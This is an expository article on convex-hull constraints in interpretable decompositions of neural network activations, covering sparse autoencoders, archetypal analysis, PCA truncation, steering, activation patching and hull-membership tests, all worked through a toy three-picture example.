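# Convex-hull constraints in interpretable decompositions of model features

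## Linear decompositions, convex hulls and examples as an index

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, or vector, called the input's activation at that layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent. Single coordinates rarely reveal this, because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. Many methods therefore write the whole activation as a weighted sum of learned component vectors, and researchers then try to interpret each component, for example as snow or a dog's ear.

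A weighted sum of meaningful components can be meaningless, because some weights may be negative or very large, or the components may lie far from anything the network has computed for a real input. Convex-hull constraints restrict the weights, the components or both so that every sum is a mixture of real examples.

### The approximation A ≈ ZD

The data matrix A contains the network's activations at a chosen layer for n inputs, or examples. It has one row per example and one column for each of the d coordinates of an activation. It can be very large. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image model whose activations have 768 coordinates. The model computes a separate activation for every patch of an image, so each example is a patch, and 1.28 million images gave over 250 million rows.

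A linear decomposition approximates the data matrix by a product of two others:

A ≈ ZD

The notation is that of Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. D is the dictionary. Each of its rows is an atom, one learned component vector with d coordinates. Z holds the codes: row i of Z lists the weights with which the atoms combine for example i. With c atoms, the approximation for one example reads

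aᵢ ≈ zᵢ₁D₁ + zᵢ₂D₂ + … + zᵢcDc

and the vector on the right is the reconstruction.

Without further conditions, this problem has no unique solution. If we multiply the dictionary by an invertible matrix and the codes by its inverse, the atoms change but the product ZD stays the same. A low reconstruction error therefore cannot show that the atoms are correct. Methods narrow the choice by adding constraints, and Rocchi and colleagues show that several well-known methods minimise the same squared error and differ only in their constraints on Z and D.

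A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that encodes an activation as non-negative weights and decodes them linearly through a dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so that reconstructions are close to the activations and most weights are zero.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes SAEs as a standard tool for extracting features, though one with systematic failure modes. The dictionary usually has more atoms than the activation has coordinates; for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues used a default of 3,840 atoms for 768 coordinates. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls non-negative weights a common but non-essential choice. Non-negativity reflects the idea that a component contributes in only one direction, as a picture can contain more or less snow but not a negative amount.

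The "≈" matters for hulls because the reconstruction is a different point from the activation. In one comparison in *Archetypal SAE*, a widely used type of SAE with 2,000 atoms accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in DINOv2's activations. The activation is a real example by definition, but the code describes the reconstruction, and nothing so far guarantees that the reconstruction resembles any example.

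### Three examples and four kinds of combination

A case small enough to draw makes the geometry concrete. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, the first measuring how strongly a picture shows snow and the second how strongly it shows a dog. The data consist of three pictures:

- an empty picture, at (0,0)
- a snow picture, at (1,0)
- a dog picture, at (0,1)

The three points are the corners of a triangle. Which other points we can build as weighted sums of them depends on which weights are allowed, and there are four standard rules.

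| Combination | Condition on the weights | Set of all results | For the three pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | linear span | the whole plane |
| Affine | sum to one, negative weights allowed | affine hull | the whole plane |
| Conic | non-negative, any sum | conic hull | all points with no negative coordinate |
| Convex | non-negative and sum to one | convex hull | the triangle with its interior |

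A convex combination of a set of points is a weighted average of them. Gallier (2008), in *Notes on Convex Sets, Polytopes, Polyhedra, Combinatorial Topology, Voronoi Diagrams*, proves that the set of all such averages is the smallest convex set containing the points, where "convex" means that the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. The data hull is the convex hull of the rows of A, which are the examples. Unless otherwise specified, the conic hull is also taken over these rows. Convex weights on the atoms keep a reconstruction inside the hull of the atoms, which may differ from the data hull because the atoms may lie anywhere.

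Consider the point (0.5, 0.3). It lies inside the triangle, and

(0.5, 0.3) = 0.2 × (0,0) + 0.5 × (1,0) + 0.3 × (0,1)

so its shares are 20 percent empty picture, 50 percent snow picture and 30 percent dog picture. For a general point (x, y), the weights that sum to one are 1 − x − y, x and y, in the same order. No other weights will do, because the three corners do not lie on one line. The point belongs to the triangle exactly when none of the three is negative. At (1,1) the formula gives −1, 1 and 1. That is a legitimate affine combination, but nobody can put minus one empty picture into a mixture.

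The shares describe a mixture of the photographs' activation vectors, not of the photographs themselves. Because a network's layers are not linear, a triple exposure of the three photographs would generally produce a different activation. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of activations the network has computed, but the network may not produce that average for any input.

The conic hull is much larger than the data hull. It is unbounded, so it contains (1000, 0), which is a thousand times the snow picture. It also depends on where zero lies. Subtracting the average of the three pictures, (1/3, 1/3), from each of them, a common step in preparing real data, moves the triangle but leaves every share unchanged. The three points then surround the origin, so their non-negative sums reach every point of the plane. For any data set centred on its mean, the conic hull is the whole linear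 span, so requiring membership in it excludes no linear combination of the examples. The position of zero is partly a matter of convention in SAEs too. In Dorrell's formulation, as in many others, the decoder adds a learned constant vector to every reconstruction, so the atoms add up from that vector rather than from the origin.

### How many examples a point needs

With 250 million rows, a weighted average could in principle use 250 million examples, too many for anyone to read. By Carathéodory's theorem, however, any point in the convex hull of a set in d-dimensional space is a convex combination of at most d+1 members of that set. Three examples are therefore always enough in the plane, and 769 are always enough for DINOv2's 768 coordinates.

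The proof is a procedure for removing one example at a time. Let a fourth picture, a dog in snow at (1,1), join the other three for the moment, and write the point (0.5, 0.3) with weights 0.3 on the empty picture, 0.4 on snow, 0.2 on the dog and 0.1 on the dog in snow. Four points in a plane are more than the geometry needs, so some pattern of adding and removing weight must leave both the point and the total unchanged. Here the pattern is easy to see, since

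(0,0) + (1,1) = (1,0) + (0,1)

Subtracting 0.1 from the weights of the empty picture and the dog in snow, and adding 0.1 to each of the other two, gives weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The fourth picture drops out, and the other three return to their earlier weights. Gallier's proof generalizes this step. Any d+2 points admit such a pattern of weight changes, so one can shift weight along it until some weight reaches zero, then repeat until at most d+1 examples remain.

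The weight can also shift the other way. Adding 0.2 to the empty picture and to the dog in snow, and taking 0.2 from the other two, gives 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. This second valid description of the same point omits the dog picture, which had a share of 30 percent in the previous one. The ambiguity is general. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) contains a proof that any point in the hull of at least d+2 points lies in the hull of at least two different groups of d+1. So a list of examples with shares is a correct account of a point but, with realistic amounts of data, almost never the only one. A method that produces such lists needs a further rule for choosing among them, and the choice can change what a reader concludes.

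The theorem is also more useful for guaranteeing that the points exist than for finding them. According to *Introduction to Coresets* (2019), the constructive proof yields the d+1 points in time that grows as n²d². For the DINOv2 data, that is on the order of 10²² steps to represent one point, and the resulting list may have 769 entries. For an approximation within a tenth of the data's diameter, 50 examples suffice in any number of dimensions, though that may be a large error for an activation.

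*Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) states both the convex and conic versions of Carathéodory's theorem. In the conic version, where weights need only be non-negative, any nonzero point of the conic hull can be written using at most d of the vectors. The convex version needs up to d + 1 because its weights must also sum to one.

The triangle illustrates these definitions reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much room there is in 768 dimensions. Gallier warns that most intuitive propositions about convex sets fail above three dimensions.

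### What it means to trace a point to examples

A code is a list of weights on atoms, but tracing a reconstruction to examples requires weights on the rows of A. This can succeed at three levels of strength.

The strongest is identity, where the reconstruction is a real example. A reconstruction at (1,0) is the snow picture with weight one, so a reader can look at the picture to see what the point stands for.

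A weighted average of named examples is a weaker but still complete description. The point (0.5, 0.3) is not a picture in the data, but its shares of three examples describe it fully.

The weakest kind of tracing is a non-negative sum whose weights are not shares. The point (1,1) is one snow picture plus one dog picture, with a total weight of two. Dividing by the total gives shares of 50 percent each, but these describe a different point, (0.5, 0.5), on the edge of the triangle. The examples account for the direction of (1,1) from the origin but not for the factor of two. Constrained SAEs of the type in *Archetypal SAE* give this kind of tracing, because every atom is a weighted average of data points but the size of the code is free. *Archetypal SAE* states that the atoms then lie in the data's convex hull and the reconstructions in its conic hull.

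A reconstruction is *indexed by real examples* when it is a real example or a weighted average of named ones. A non-negative sum does not qualify unless its weights add up to one. Allowing every non-negative sum (the conic hull) would admit the sum of a thousand snow pictures and, after centring, any linear combination of the examples, including those with negative weights. This rule only defines the term and does not imply that the point (1,1) is unrealistic, since that point might well be the activation of an ordinary photograph of a dog in snow.

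By definition, every point in the data hull can be indexed by at least one list of examples and their shares, which are non-negative weights that sum to one and reproduce the point. No point outside the hull has such a list. A method can produce reconstructions in the hull without computing the shares, in which case the user has to find them separately. Other methods output the list directly. The classic case is archetypal analysis, which uses convex weights both to build atoms from examples and to build reconstructions from atoms.

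Most dictionaries in use have no such constraint. Fel and colleagues observe that standard SAEs, whose atoms are free, can produce reconstructions outside the convex hull of the data. Such reconstructions are sometimes easy to recognise. Many networks pass their activations through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no real activation at that stage has a negative coordinate. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that principal component analysis, which describes data by its directions of greatest variance and allows weights of either sign, can reconstruct such activations with negative values. The point (1,1), which lies outside the triangle, is harder to recognise because both coordinates are values that real pictures have and only their combination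 is new.

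## How a reconstruction ends up outside the data hull

If every atom is a weighted average of examples, and every code has non-negative weights that sum to one, we can multiply the weights through to write the reconstruction as a weighted average of examples, so it lies in the data hull. A reconstruction outside the hull therefore involves an atom outside the hull, weights that don't sum to one, or a negative weight. These faults can be present from the start, or they can arise when somebody drops terms from a sum or edits a code after training. A reconstruction with any of these faults can still happen to lie inside the hull.

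### Atoms away from the data

In the earlier three-picture example, the empty picture is at (0,0), snow is at (1,0) and the dog is at (0,1). If a method uses convex weights but has learned the atoms (0,0), (1.5,0) and (0,1.5), it can still reconstruct every picture exactly. The snow picture is one third of the first atom plus two thirds of the second. Because the reconstruction error is zero, training does not move the atoms. Yet equal weights on the second and third atoms give (0.75,0.75), which lies outside the triangle formed by the three pictures, and the atom (1.5,0) represents more snow than any picture contains.

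In practice, atoms drift away from the data. Fel and colleagues scored how far the atoms for DINOv2 lay from real activations, with lower scores for closer atoms. A widely used type of SAE scored 0.551, while a version whose atoms had to stay near the hull of cluster averages scored 0.060. Requiring atoms and codes to be non-negative, as non-negative matrix factorization does, is not enough to prevent the drift. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two atoms span a cone that contains the data. The cone could widen, which would move the atoms further from the data.

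When a method doesn't limit the size of its weights, moving an atom farther from the origin has the same effect as increasing its weight. For example, (1.5, 0) at weight 1 and (1, 0) at weight 1.5 contribute the same vector, so only an atom's direction has a fixed meaning.

### Weights with the wrong total

If the atoms are two real examples, (1,0) and (0,1), and each has a weight of 1, the reconstruction is (1,1). Every example satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, where x₁ is snow and x₂ is dog, and so does every weighted average of examples. The sum at (1,1) is 2, so the reconstruction is outside the data hull.

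SAEs allow this by design. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with reconstructions of the form

x̂ = b + f₁D₁ + f₂D₂ + … + f_F D_F

Here b is a learned constant vector and the weights f are non-negative. Training penalises large weights, which keeps their total low but doesn't fix it at a set value. On average, fewer than 300 of as many as 34 million weights were active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

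If s is the total of the weights, we can rewrite the same sum as

x̂ = (1 − s)b + f₁(b + D₁) + … + f_F(b + D_F)

These weights always sum to one, but the weight on b is negative when s exceeds one. For (1,1), with b at the empty picture, that weight is minus one, the same weight the empty picture had in the earlier calculation.

Weights that sum to less than one still give a point in the triangle, because the missing weight goes to the empty picture at zero. Without that picture, the hull shrinks to the line segment between snow and dog, and weights of 0.3 and 0.3 give (0.3, 0.3), which is off the segment. Real activations can lie well away from zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between cluster centres of 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for the small language model Pythia-160m, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.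 Subtracting the mean reduced both values to about zero. Such an offset does not prove that zero lies outside the hull, but that zero lies inside is not a safe assumption either.

### Negative weights

A reconstruction can fall outside the data hull even when its weights sum to one, if some of them are negative. For example, one snow picture plus half an empty picture minus half a dog picture gives (1, −0.5), where the first coordinate measures snow and the second measures dog. The dog value is lower than that of a picture with no dog. In a table of eleven methods in their survey, Alcacer and colleagues list principal component analysis as the only one with no restriction of this kind on either weights or atoms. They also report that concern about its interpretability led researchers in the 1990s to propose several constrained alternatives, including one that made both matrices non-negative.

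A non-negative code can still subtract if its atoms have negative coordinates. The atom (0,−1) at weight 0.5 removes half a dog, just as the dog atom (0,1) does at weight −0.5. The usual SAE has non-negative weights but unconstrained atoms, so it can subtract in this way.

### Dropping components

Principal component analysis describes each example as the average of the data plus multiples of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance they capture. The description is exact when it uses all the directions. People usually keep only the first few, and the resulting reconstruction of a real example can fall outside the hull.

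The average of the three pictures is (1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it leaves

- empty: (−1/3, −1/3)
- snow: (2/3, −1/3)
- dog: (−1/3, 2/3)

The direction of greatest variance runs from dog to snow, with unit vector u = (1,−1)/√2. The squared projections of the three centred points onto u sum to 1, and those onto the perpendicular direction (1,1)/√2 sum to 1/3, so u captures three quarters of the variance.

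To reconstruct the snow picture from u alone, we first find how far it lies along u:

(2/3 × 1 + (−1/3) × (−1)) / √2 = 1/√2

We then go that far along u from the average:

(1/3, 1/3) + (1/√2) × (1,−1)/√2 = (1/3, 1/3) + (1/2, −1/2) = (5/6, −1/6)

The snow picture is reconstructed as (5/6, −1/6), with a negative amount of dog. Its weights on the empty, snow and dog pictures are 1/3, 5/6 and −1/6, and the negative weight places it outside the triangle. Adding the missing second component, (1/6, 1/6), would restore the original picture at (1, 0). By symmetry, the dog picture becomes (−1/6, 5/6), with a negative amount of snow. The empty picture becomes (1/3, 1/3), which is inside the triangle but now shows some snow and some dog.

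Better optimisation would not help, because no other straight line gives a smaller total squared error for these three points. The line through the average leaves the triangle before it reaches the projections of snow and dog.

Some SAEs also truncate their codes. As Brzozowski and Chung explain, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest weights in each code and sets the others to zero. Training can adapt the atoms to this truncation because the reconstruction error is computed from the remaining terms. But a researcher who then summarises an activation by its five strongest atoms truncates the code again. The atoms were not trained for this second truncation, and the omitted atoms may have been cancelling part of those five.

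### Editing a code after training

Researchers also move points outside the hull deliberately. In steering, they change a model's activations while it runs to change its output, for example by raising a single weight in a code. The point (0.5,0.3) has weight 0.5 on the snow atom (1,0), and raising that weight to 2 moves the point to (2,0.3).

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure for SAEs, following Templeton and colleagues. They encode the activation x, record the error x − x̂, set the weight of one chosen atom to a value α, decode the edited code, and add the recorded error back. Most of this cancels. If the atom D had weight z before the edit, the model receives

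x + (α − z)D

The edit therefore starts from the real activation, not its imperfect reconstruction. If x is one of the examples, any departure from the hull comes from the added multiple of D. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values of α, from 100 to 575, and chose the best for each atom by rating the generated text for fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. This method keeps the edited activation near real ones only to the extent that moving away from them makes the text worse.

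The other common edit adds the difference between two vectors to an activation. *Topological Steering* (2026) takes the average activation for prompts that show a desired behaviour and subtracts the average for prompts that show the opposite. Both averages lie in the data hull, but the weights in their difference sum to zero. Adding α times the difference therefore keeps the total weight at one, but gives the second group of examples a total weight of −α.

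On the triangle, snow minus dog is (1,−1). Adding it to the dog picture gives (1,0), the real snow picture, but adding it to the snow picture gives (2,−1), which is outside the hull. Whether an edit leaves the hull therefore depends on its starting point, direction and strength. Strength matters because the hull of finitely many examples is bounded, so a large enough multiple of any nonzero vector will leave it from any starting point.

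Measurements on language models suggest that strong steering can push activations outside the data hull. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering with three atoms at a coefficient of 500 made activations 1.56 times as long on average, and an automatic check flagged none of 72 outputs as degenerate. At a coefficient of 1,000, the activations were 2.56 times as long, and the check flagged all 72 outputs. No point in the hull is longer than the longest example, so activations that grow this much have probably left it. This is not certain, because the growth is measured against the same prompts before steering, and other prompts may produce much longer activations.

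*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a realistically initialised model, adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces, and it extends the result to trained models. Such an activation can still lie inside the hull, because the hull can contain averages of activations that no input produces.

### Testing whether a point is in the hull

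In two dimensions we can draw the triangle and look. With hundreds of coordinates we need a calculation, and the most informative one searches for the closest weighted average of examples. For a point p and examples a₁, …, aₙ, it chooses weights λ to

minimise ‖p − (λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ)‖²
subject to λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

This is a quadratic programme because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in the weights and the constraints are linear. The minimum is zero exactly when p is in the hull. Otherwise, the square root of the minimum is the distance from p to the hull, and the minimising weights give the nearest hull point as a mixture of examples.

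For p = (1,1), with weights λ₁ on snow and λ₂ on the dog, the squared distance is (1 − λ₁)² + (1 − λ₂)². Both terms shrink as the weights grow, so the best solution puts zero weight on the empty picture, which leaves λ₂ = 1 − λ₁. The squared distance is then (1 − λ₁)² + λ₁², which is smallest at λ₁ = 0.5. The nearest hull point is (0.5,0.5), half snow and half dog, at a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. This distance can also measure how badly a list of examples explains a point.

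A simpler test is enough for a yes-or-no answer. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, use a linear programme to search for convex weights that reproduce p exactly. Its objective is constant, so it can stop at the first set of weights that meets the conditions. If no such set exists, p is outside the hull. The weights must be non-negative, because otherwise (1,1) would pass. Neither test requires finding the faces of the hull. Barbiero and colleagues note that finding them is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in polynomial time, whereas their check takes polynomial time.

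A polynomial-time method can still be too slow. For the DINOv2 data, the linear programme would have 250 million unknown weights and 769 equations, one for each coordinate and one for the sum of the weights. *Spherical Triangle Algorithm* (2018) describes polynomial-time methods as prohibitive when both the number of points and the dimension are large. Large problems therefore need iterative methods, which approach the answer in many steps that each take little computation.

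*First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos, 2021) compares several methods for testing whether a point p is in the convex hull of a set of examples. One of them, the Triangle Algorithm, keeps a current hull point q, which starts at the example nearest to p. At each step it looks for an example that is at least as close to p as to q. If it finds one, it moves q to the point closest to p on the line segment between q and that example. If every example is closer to q than to p, then p is outside the hull and the search can end.

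For (1,1), this takes one move. The snow and dog pictures are equally near (1,1), so we can start q at snow. The dog picture is closer to (1,1) than to q (distance 1 versus 1.41), so q moves towards it and stops at (0.5,0.5). All three pictures are now closer to q than to (1,1), so (1,1) is outside the hull.

In the standard version, each step takes about one multiplication for every number in the data matrix, or roughly 190 billion for DINOv2. A point outside the hull takes at most 48R²/Δ² steps, where Δ is its distance to the hull and R its distance to the farthest example, so a point ten times closer to the hull may need a hundred times as many steps. For a point inside, reaching an error of at most εR takes at most 48/ε² steps, which is 4.8 billion at the tolerance of 0.0001 that Filippozzi and colleagues used. But in their experiments, with up to 100,000 random points in 100 dimensions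 and a test point well inside the hull, two of the methods took no more than 118 steps and a third averaged 12, though each of its steps took more computation.

The full quadratic programme is also feasible at moderate size. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) solved it for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. To save time, he began with part of the data and added the rest in pieces, starting each round from the previous solution. A faster approximate method usually estimated the distance to the hull well, but the nearest points it produced were not clear enough as images. Viewing the nearest point may therefore require a more exact solution than estimating the distance.

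A one-sided check takes less compute by using fewer points, such as a sample of the examples or their cluster averages. The hull of these points lies within the data hull, so any point inside it is also inside the data hull, but a point outside it may still be inside the data hull.

Measuring a reconstruction's distance from the hull is often worth the extra computation, because even a negligible error can put it outside. The triangle's corner at the snow picture spans 45 of the 360 degrees around that point, so a tiny error in a random direction leaves the hull seven times out of eight. Barbiero and colleagues add that when there are fewer examples than coordinates, a new point almost never falls in the hull.

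### The inequality that separates a point from the data

The point (1,1) breaks the rule x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which all three pictures obey. Such a rule exists for every point outside the hull. In general, a point p lies outside the hull of finitely many examples exactly when there are a vector w and a number c such that

w·a ≤ c for every example a, but w·p > c

where w·a is the weighted sum of a's coordinates, with the entries of w as weights.

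In one half of the proof, p is a weighted average of examples a, so w·p is the same weighted average of the values w·a. Those values are all at most c, so w·p is also at most c. A point with w·p > c is therefore outside the hull.

For the other half, suppose that p is outside the hull, and let q be the nearest hull point. Take w = p − q and c = w·q. Then w·p exceeds c by ‖p − q‖², which is positive. No example a can have w·a > c. If one did, the directions from q to p and from q to a would form an angle of less than 90 degrees, so a short enough step from q towards a would end closer to p. That step stays in the hull, because the hull contains the whole segment from q to a, and this contradicts the choice of q as the nearest hull point.

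The proof also shows how to find the inequality, since the quadratic programme supplies q. For (1,1), q = (0.5,0.5) and w = (0.5,0.5), which gives 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.5. Doubling both sides gives the familiar rule x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The same calculation works for the other points.

| Source of the point | Point | Nearest hull point | Distance | Inequality it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant atoms | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 |
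| Total weight of two | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Negative weight | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | x₂ ≥ 0 |
| One principal component | (5/6, −1/6) | (5/6, 0) | 0.17 | x₂ ≥ 0 |
| Raised weight | (2, 0.3) | (1, 0) | 1.04 | x₁ + 0.3x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Added difference | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | 1.41 | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 |

A test of whether a point lies in the convex hull can justify either answer. *A Triangle Algorithm for Semidefinite Version of Convex Hull Membership Problem* (2019) defines the solution for a point inside the hull as a convex combination of the examples, and for a point outside it as a certificate, in practice a separating hyperplane. A hyperplane is the set of points x where w·x equals a constant, which is a line in two dimensions. A reader can check the certificate by computing the weighted sum w·x for each example.

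The inequality gives "unrealistic combination" a precise meaning: some weighted sum of the point's coordinates is larger than it is for any example.

This meaning depends on the examples. Adding one photograph of a dog in snow, at (1,1), would enlarge the hull to a square, and the rule x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 would no longer hold. The hull also captures only linear rules. None of the three pictures shows both snow and a dog, so they all obey x₁ × x₂ = 0. The point (0.5,0.3) breaks that rule but is still in the hull, because the rule involves a product, which linear inequalities can't express.

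The violated inequality also doesn't have to correspond to a recognisable concept. In the triangle, the coordinates are snow and dog, so x₂ ≥ 0 is easy to interpret. In DINOv2, w would have 768 entries, and the violated inequality might involve all of them.

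## Why points outside the hull are hard to interpret

A separating inequality proves that a point lies outside the data hull, but it doesn't show what the point represents. Such a point isn't a mixture of examples, so a reader can't interpret it by looking at the examples that make it up. The network may also process the point differently from any real input, and an SAE can return a misleading code for it.

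Most of the evidence comes from studies of unusual points in general. The experiments on trained networks in this section measured distance from typical activations or changes in the network's output, and none tested whether a point was in the hull. Neither measurement can replace a hull test, because a point can be far from every example and still inside the hull, or very close to an example and just outside the hull.

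### No list of examples with shares

A reader can interpret a point inside the hull by looking at the examples and their shares. The point (1,1) is outside the hull, and its weights on the empty, snow and dog pictures are −1, 1 and 1, which aren't shares because one is negative.

Allowing negative weights also lets the other weights grow without limit. If we add a fourth picture at (0.5,0.5), the average of the snow and dog pictures, we can raise the weights on snow and dog by 50 each and lower the weight on the fourth picture by 100 without changing the point or the total. The weights for (1,1) are then −1, 51, 51 and −100, and this list is as correct as the one with three weights. Convex weights are not unique either, but each lies between zero and one, so a reader can interpret it as a part of the whole.

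Reporting the nearest hull point instead would give proper shares, but the examples wouldn't account for its distance from (1,1).

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares how much real examples and feature visualisations help people predict what activates a network. Feature visualisations are synthetic images that an optimiser generates to activate a chosen part of a network strongly. The network was Inception V1, an image classifier. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one feature map (a detector that the network applies across the whole image) and then chose which of two new photographs also activated that feature map strongly.

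The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent of the time with photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment by the same team, with 23 participants, repeated the result. Experts and lay people both did better with photographs. The advantage remained when participants saw only one reference image, with 73 percent correct for photographs and 65 percent for synthetic images.

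This is good evidence that examples help, but only indirect evidence about hulls. The test images were also photographs, which may have favoured photographs as references. The synthetic images were real inputs too, so the network did compute their activations, whether or not those lie inside the hull. Participants also judged one feature map at a time, so they never had to interpret a mixture such as "50 percent snow, 30 percent dog, 20 percent empty".

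### Explanations that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere

Statisticians raised a similar concern earlier. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, study "what if" questions about conditions far from the available data. They prove that answers depend more on the chosen model as the question moves farther from the data, and they use the convex hull to identify questions that require extrapolation. They test hull membership directly, but on social science data rather than activations.

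In the three-picture example, suppose a quantity is 0 for the empty picture and 1 for each of the other two. The formulas x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ both fit these values exactly.

| Point | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), in the hull | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1), outside | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 10), far outside | 20 | −80 |

The two formulas differ by at most 0.25 inside the triangle, but the gap between them can grow without limit outside it. The hull alone doesn't guarantee close agreement inside it. If we multiply the product term by 40, the second formula still fits all three pictures but differs from the first by 10 at (0.5,0.5). Even inside the hull, we have to assume that the true relationship doesn't bend too sharply between examples.

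The hull can also be too strict. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009) replies to critics who had proposed other measures. King and Zeng accept that their own measure may be too conservative if the critics' assumptions hold, but add that observational data cannot test those assumptions. Someone with independent grounds for x₁ + x₂ may reasonably use it at (1,1).

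In a neural network, unlike in this setting, a researcher can feed any vector into the remaining layers and read off the output, so the response at (1,1) can be measured. How to explain that response is still uncertain. Two accounts of how a network works can make the same predictions for every activation that real inputs produce and different predictions elsewhere, so an experiment outside the hull may support the wrong account.

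### Patches that work through an inactive pathway

In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input, replace part of an activation with its value from another input, and observe the output. Subspace patching replaces only the component along a chosen direction. If the output changes as though some concept had changed, that does not by itself show that the network represents the concept along that direction.

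*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network for which this conclusion fails. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output depends on x only through h₃. Although h₁ also varies with the input, it has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input.

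Suppose we now patch from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, which starts with hidden values (1,0,1). Patching h₃ gives (1,0,5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3,2,1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second patch takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, so it produces the right answer through a pathway that no real input activates.

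Since every natural activation has h₂ = 0, the point (3,2,1) lies outside the data hull. So does (1,0,5), because every natural activation has h₁ = h₃. A hull test would flag both patches, including the one that goes through the network's real mechanism.

Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, where the right answer is the recipient's name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction until patching along it has the intended effect, here making the model prefer the wrong name. In one of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, the patch cut the preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. It cut the preference by only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, though this removal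 should have made no difference if the rest of the direction carried the information. Replacing the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add, cut the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5 percent after a comparable removal. Subspace patching can therefore find directions that the model does use.

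Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases on a task the model gets right 91.6 percent of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued for measuring the model's preference between answers instead, because several components can share one signal, so a large contribution from one may not change the answer.

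Wu and colleagues also object that the removal test can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, they keep only the part of the h₃ direction that affects the output, which is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, but only because the vector is too short. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the drop larger. Because the network has only one output, any direction that affects the output passes the rescaled test. We therefore can't use this network to judge whether the test is good.

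Their broader point still holds. Nothing keeps natural activations out of directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may well include an ignored part. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the coordinates of the tiny network's hidden layer swaps the roles of the faithful and the suspicious direction. They argue that such a rotation would have to mix separate components in a real transformer. They also find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain two representations of the same thing that exactly cancel.

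### Harmless and pernicious departures

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how far common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. They tested three methods on language models: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching with DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that points in one cloud must travel to turn it into another. For each method, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural activations.

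One of Grant and colleagues' additional measures rebuilds a point from its nearest natural neighbours, using weights that sum to one. They call the result a convex combination, but the formula allows negative weights. The measure therefore tests whether the point lies in the affine hull rather than the convex hull, and (1,1) would pass.

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it. For example, if a weight matrix W maps a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to an activation h changes nothing downstream. A departure is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate, or if it sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in another context. They stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made, because a departure can leave a layer's output intact and still mislead someone studying individual weights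 inside the layer.

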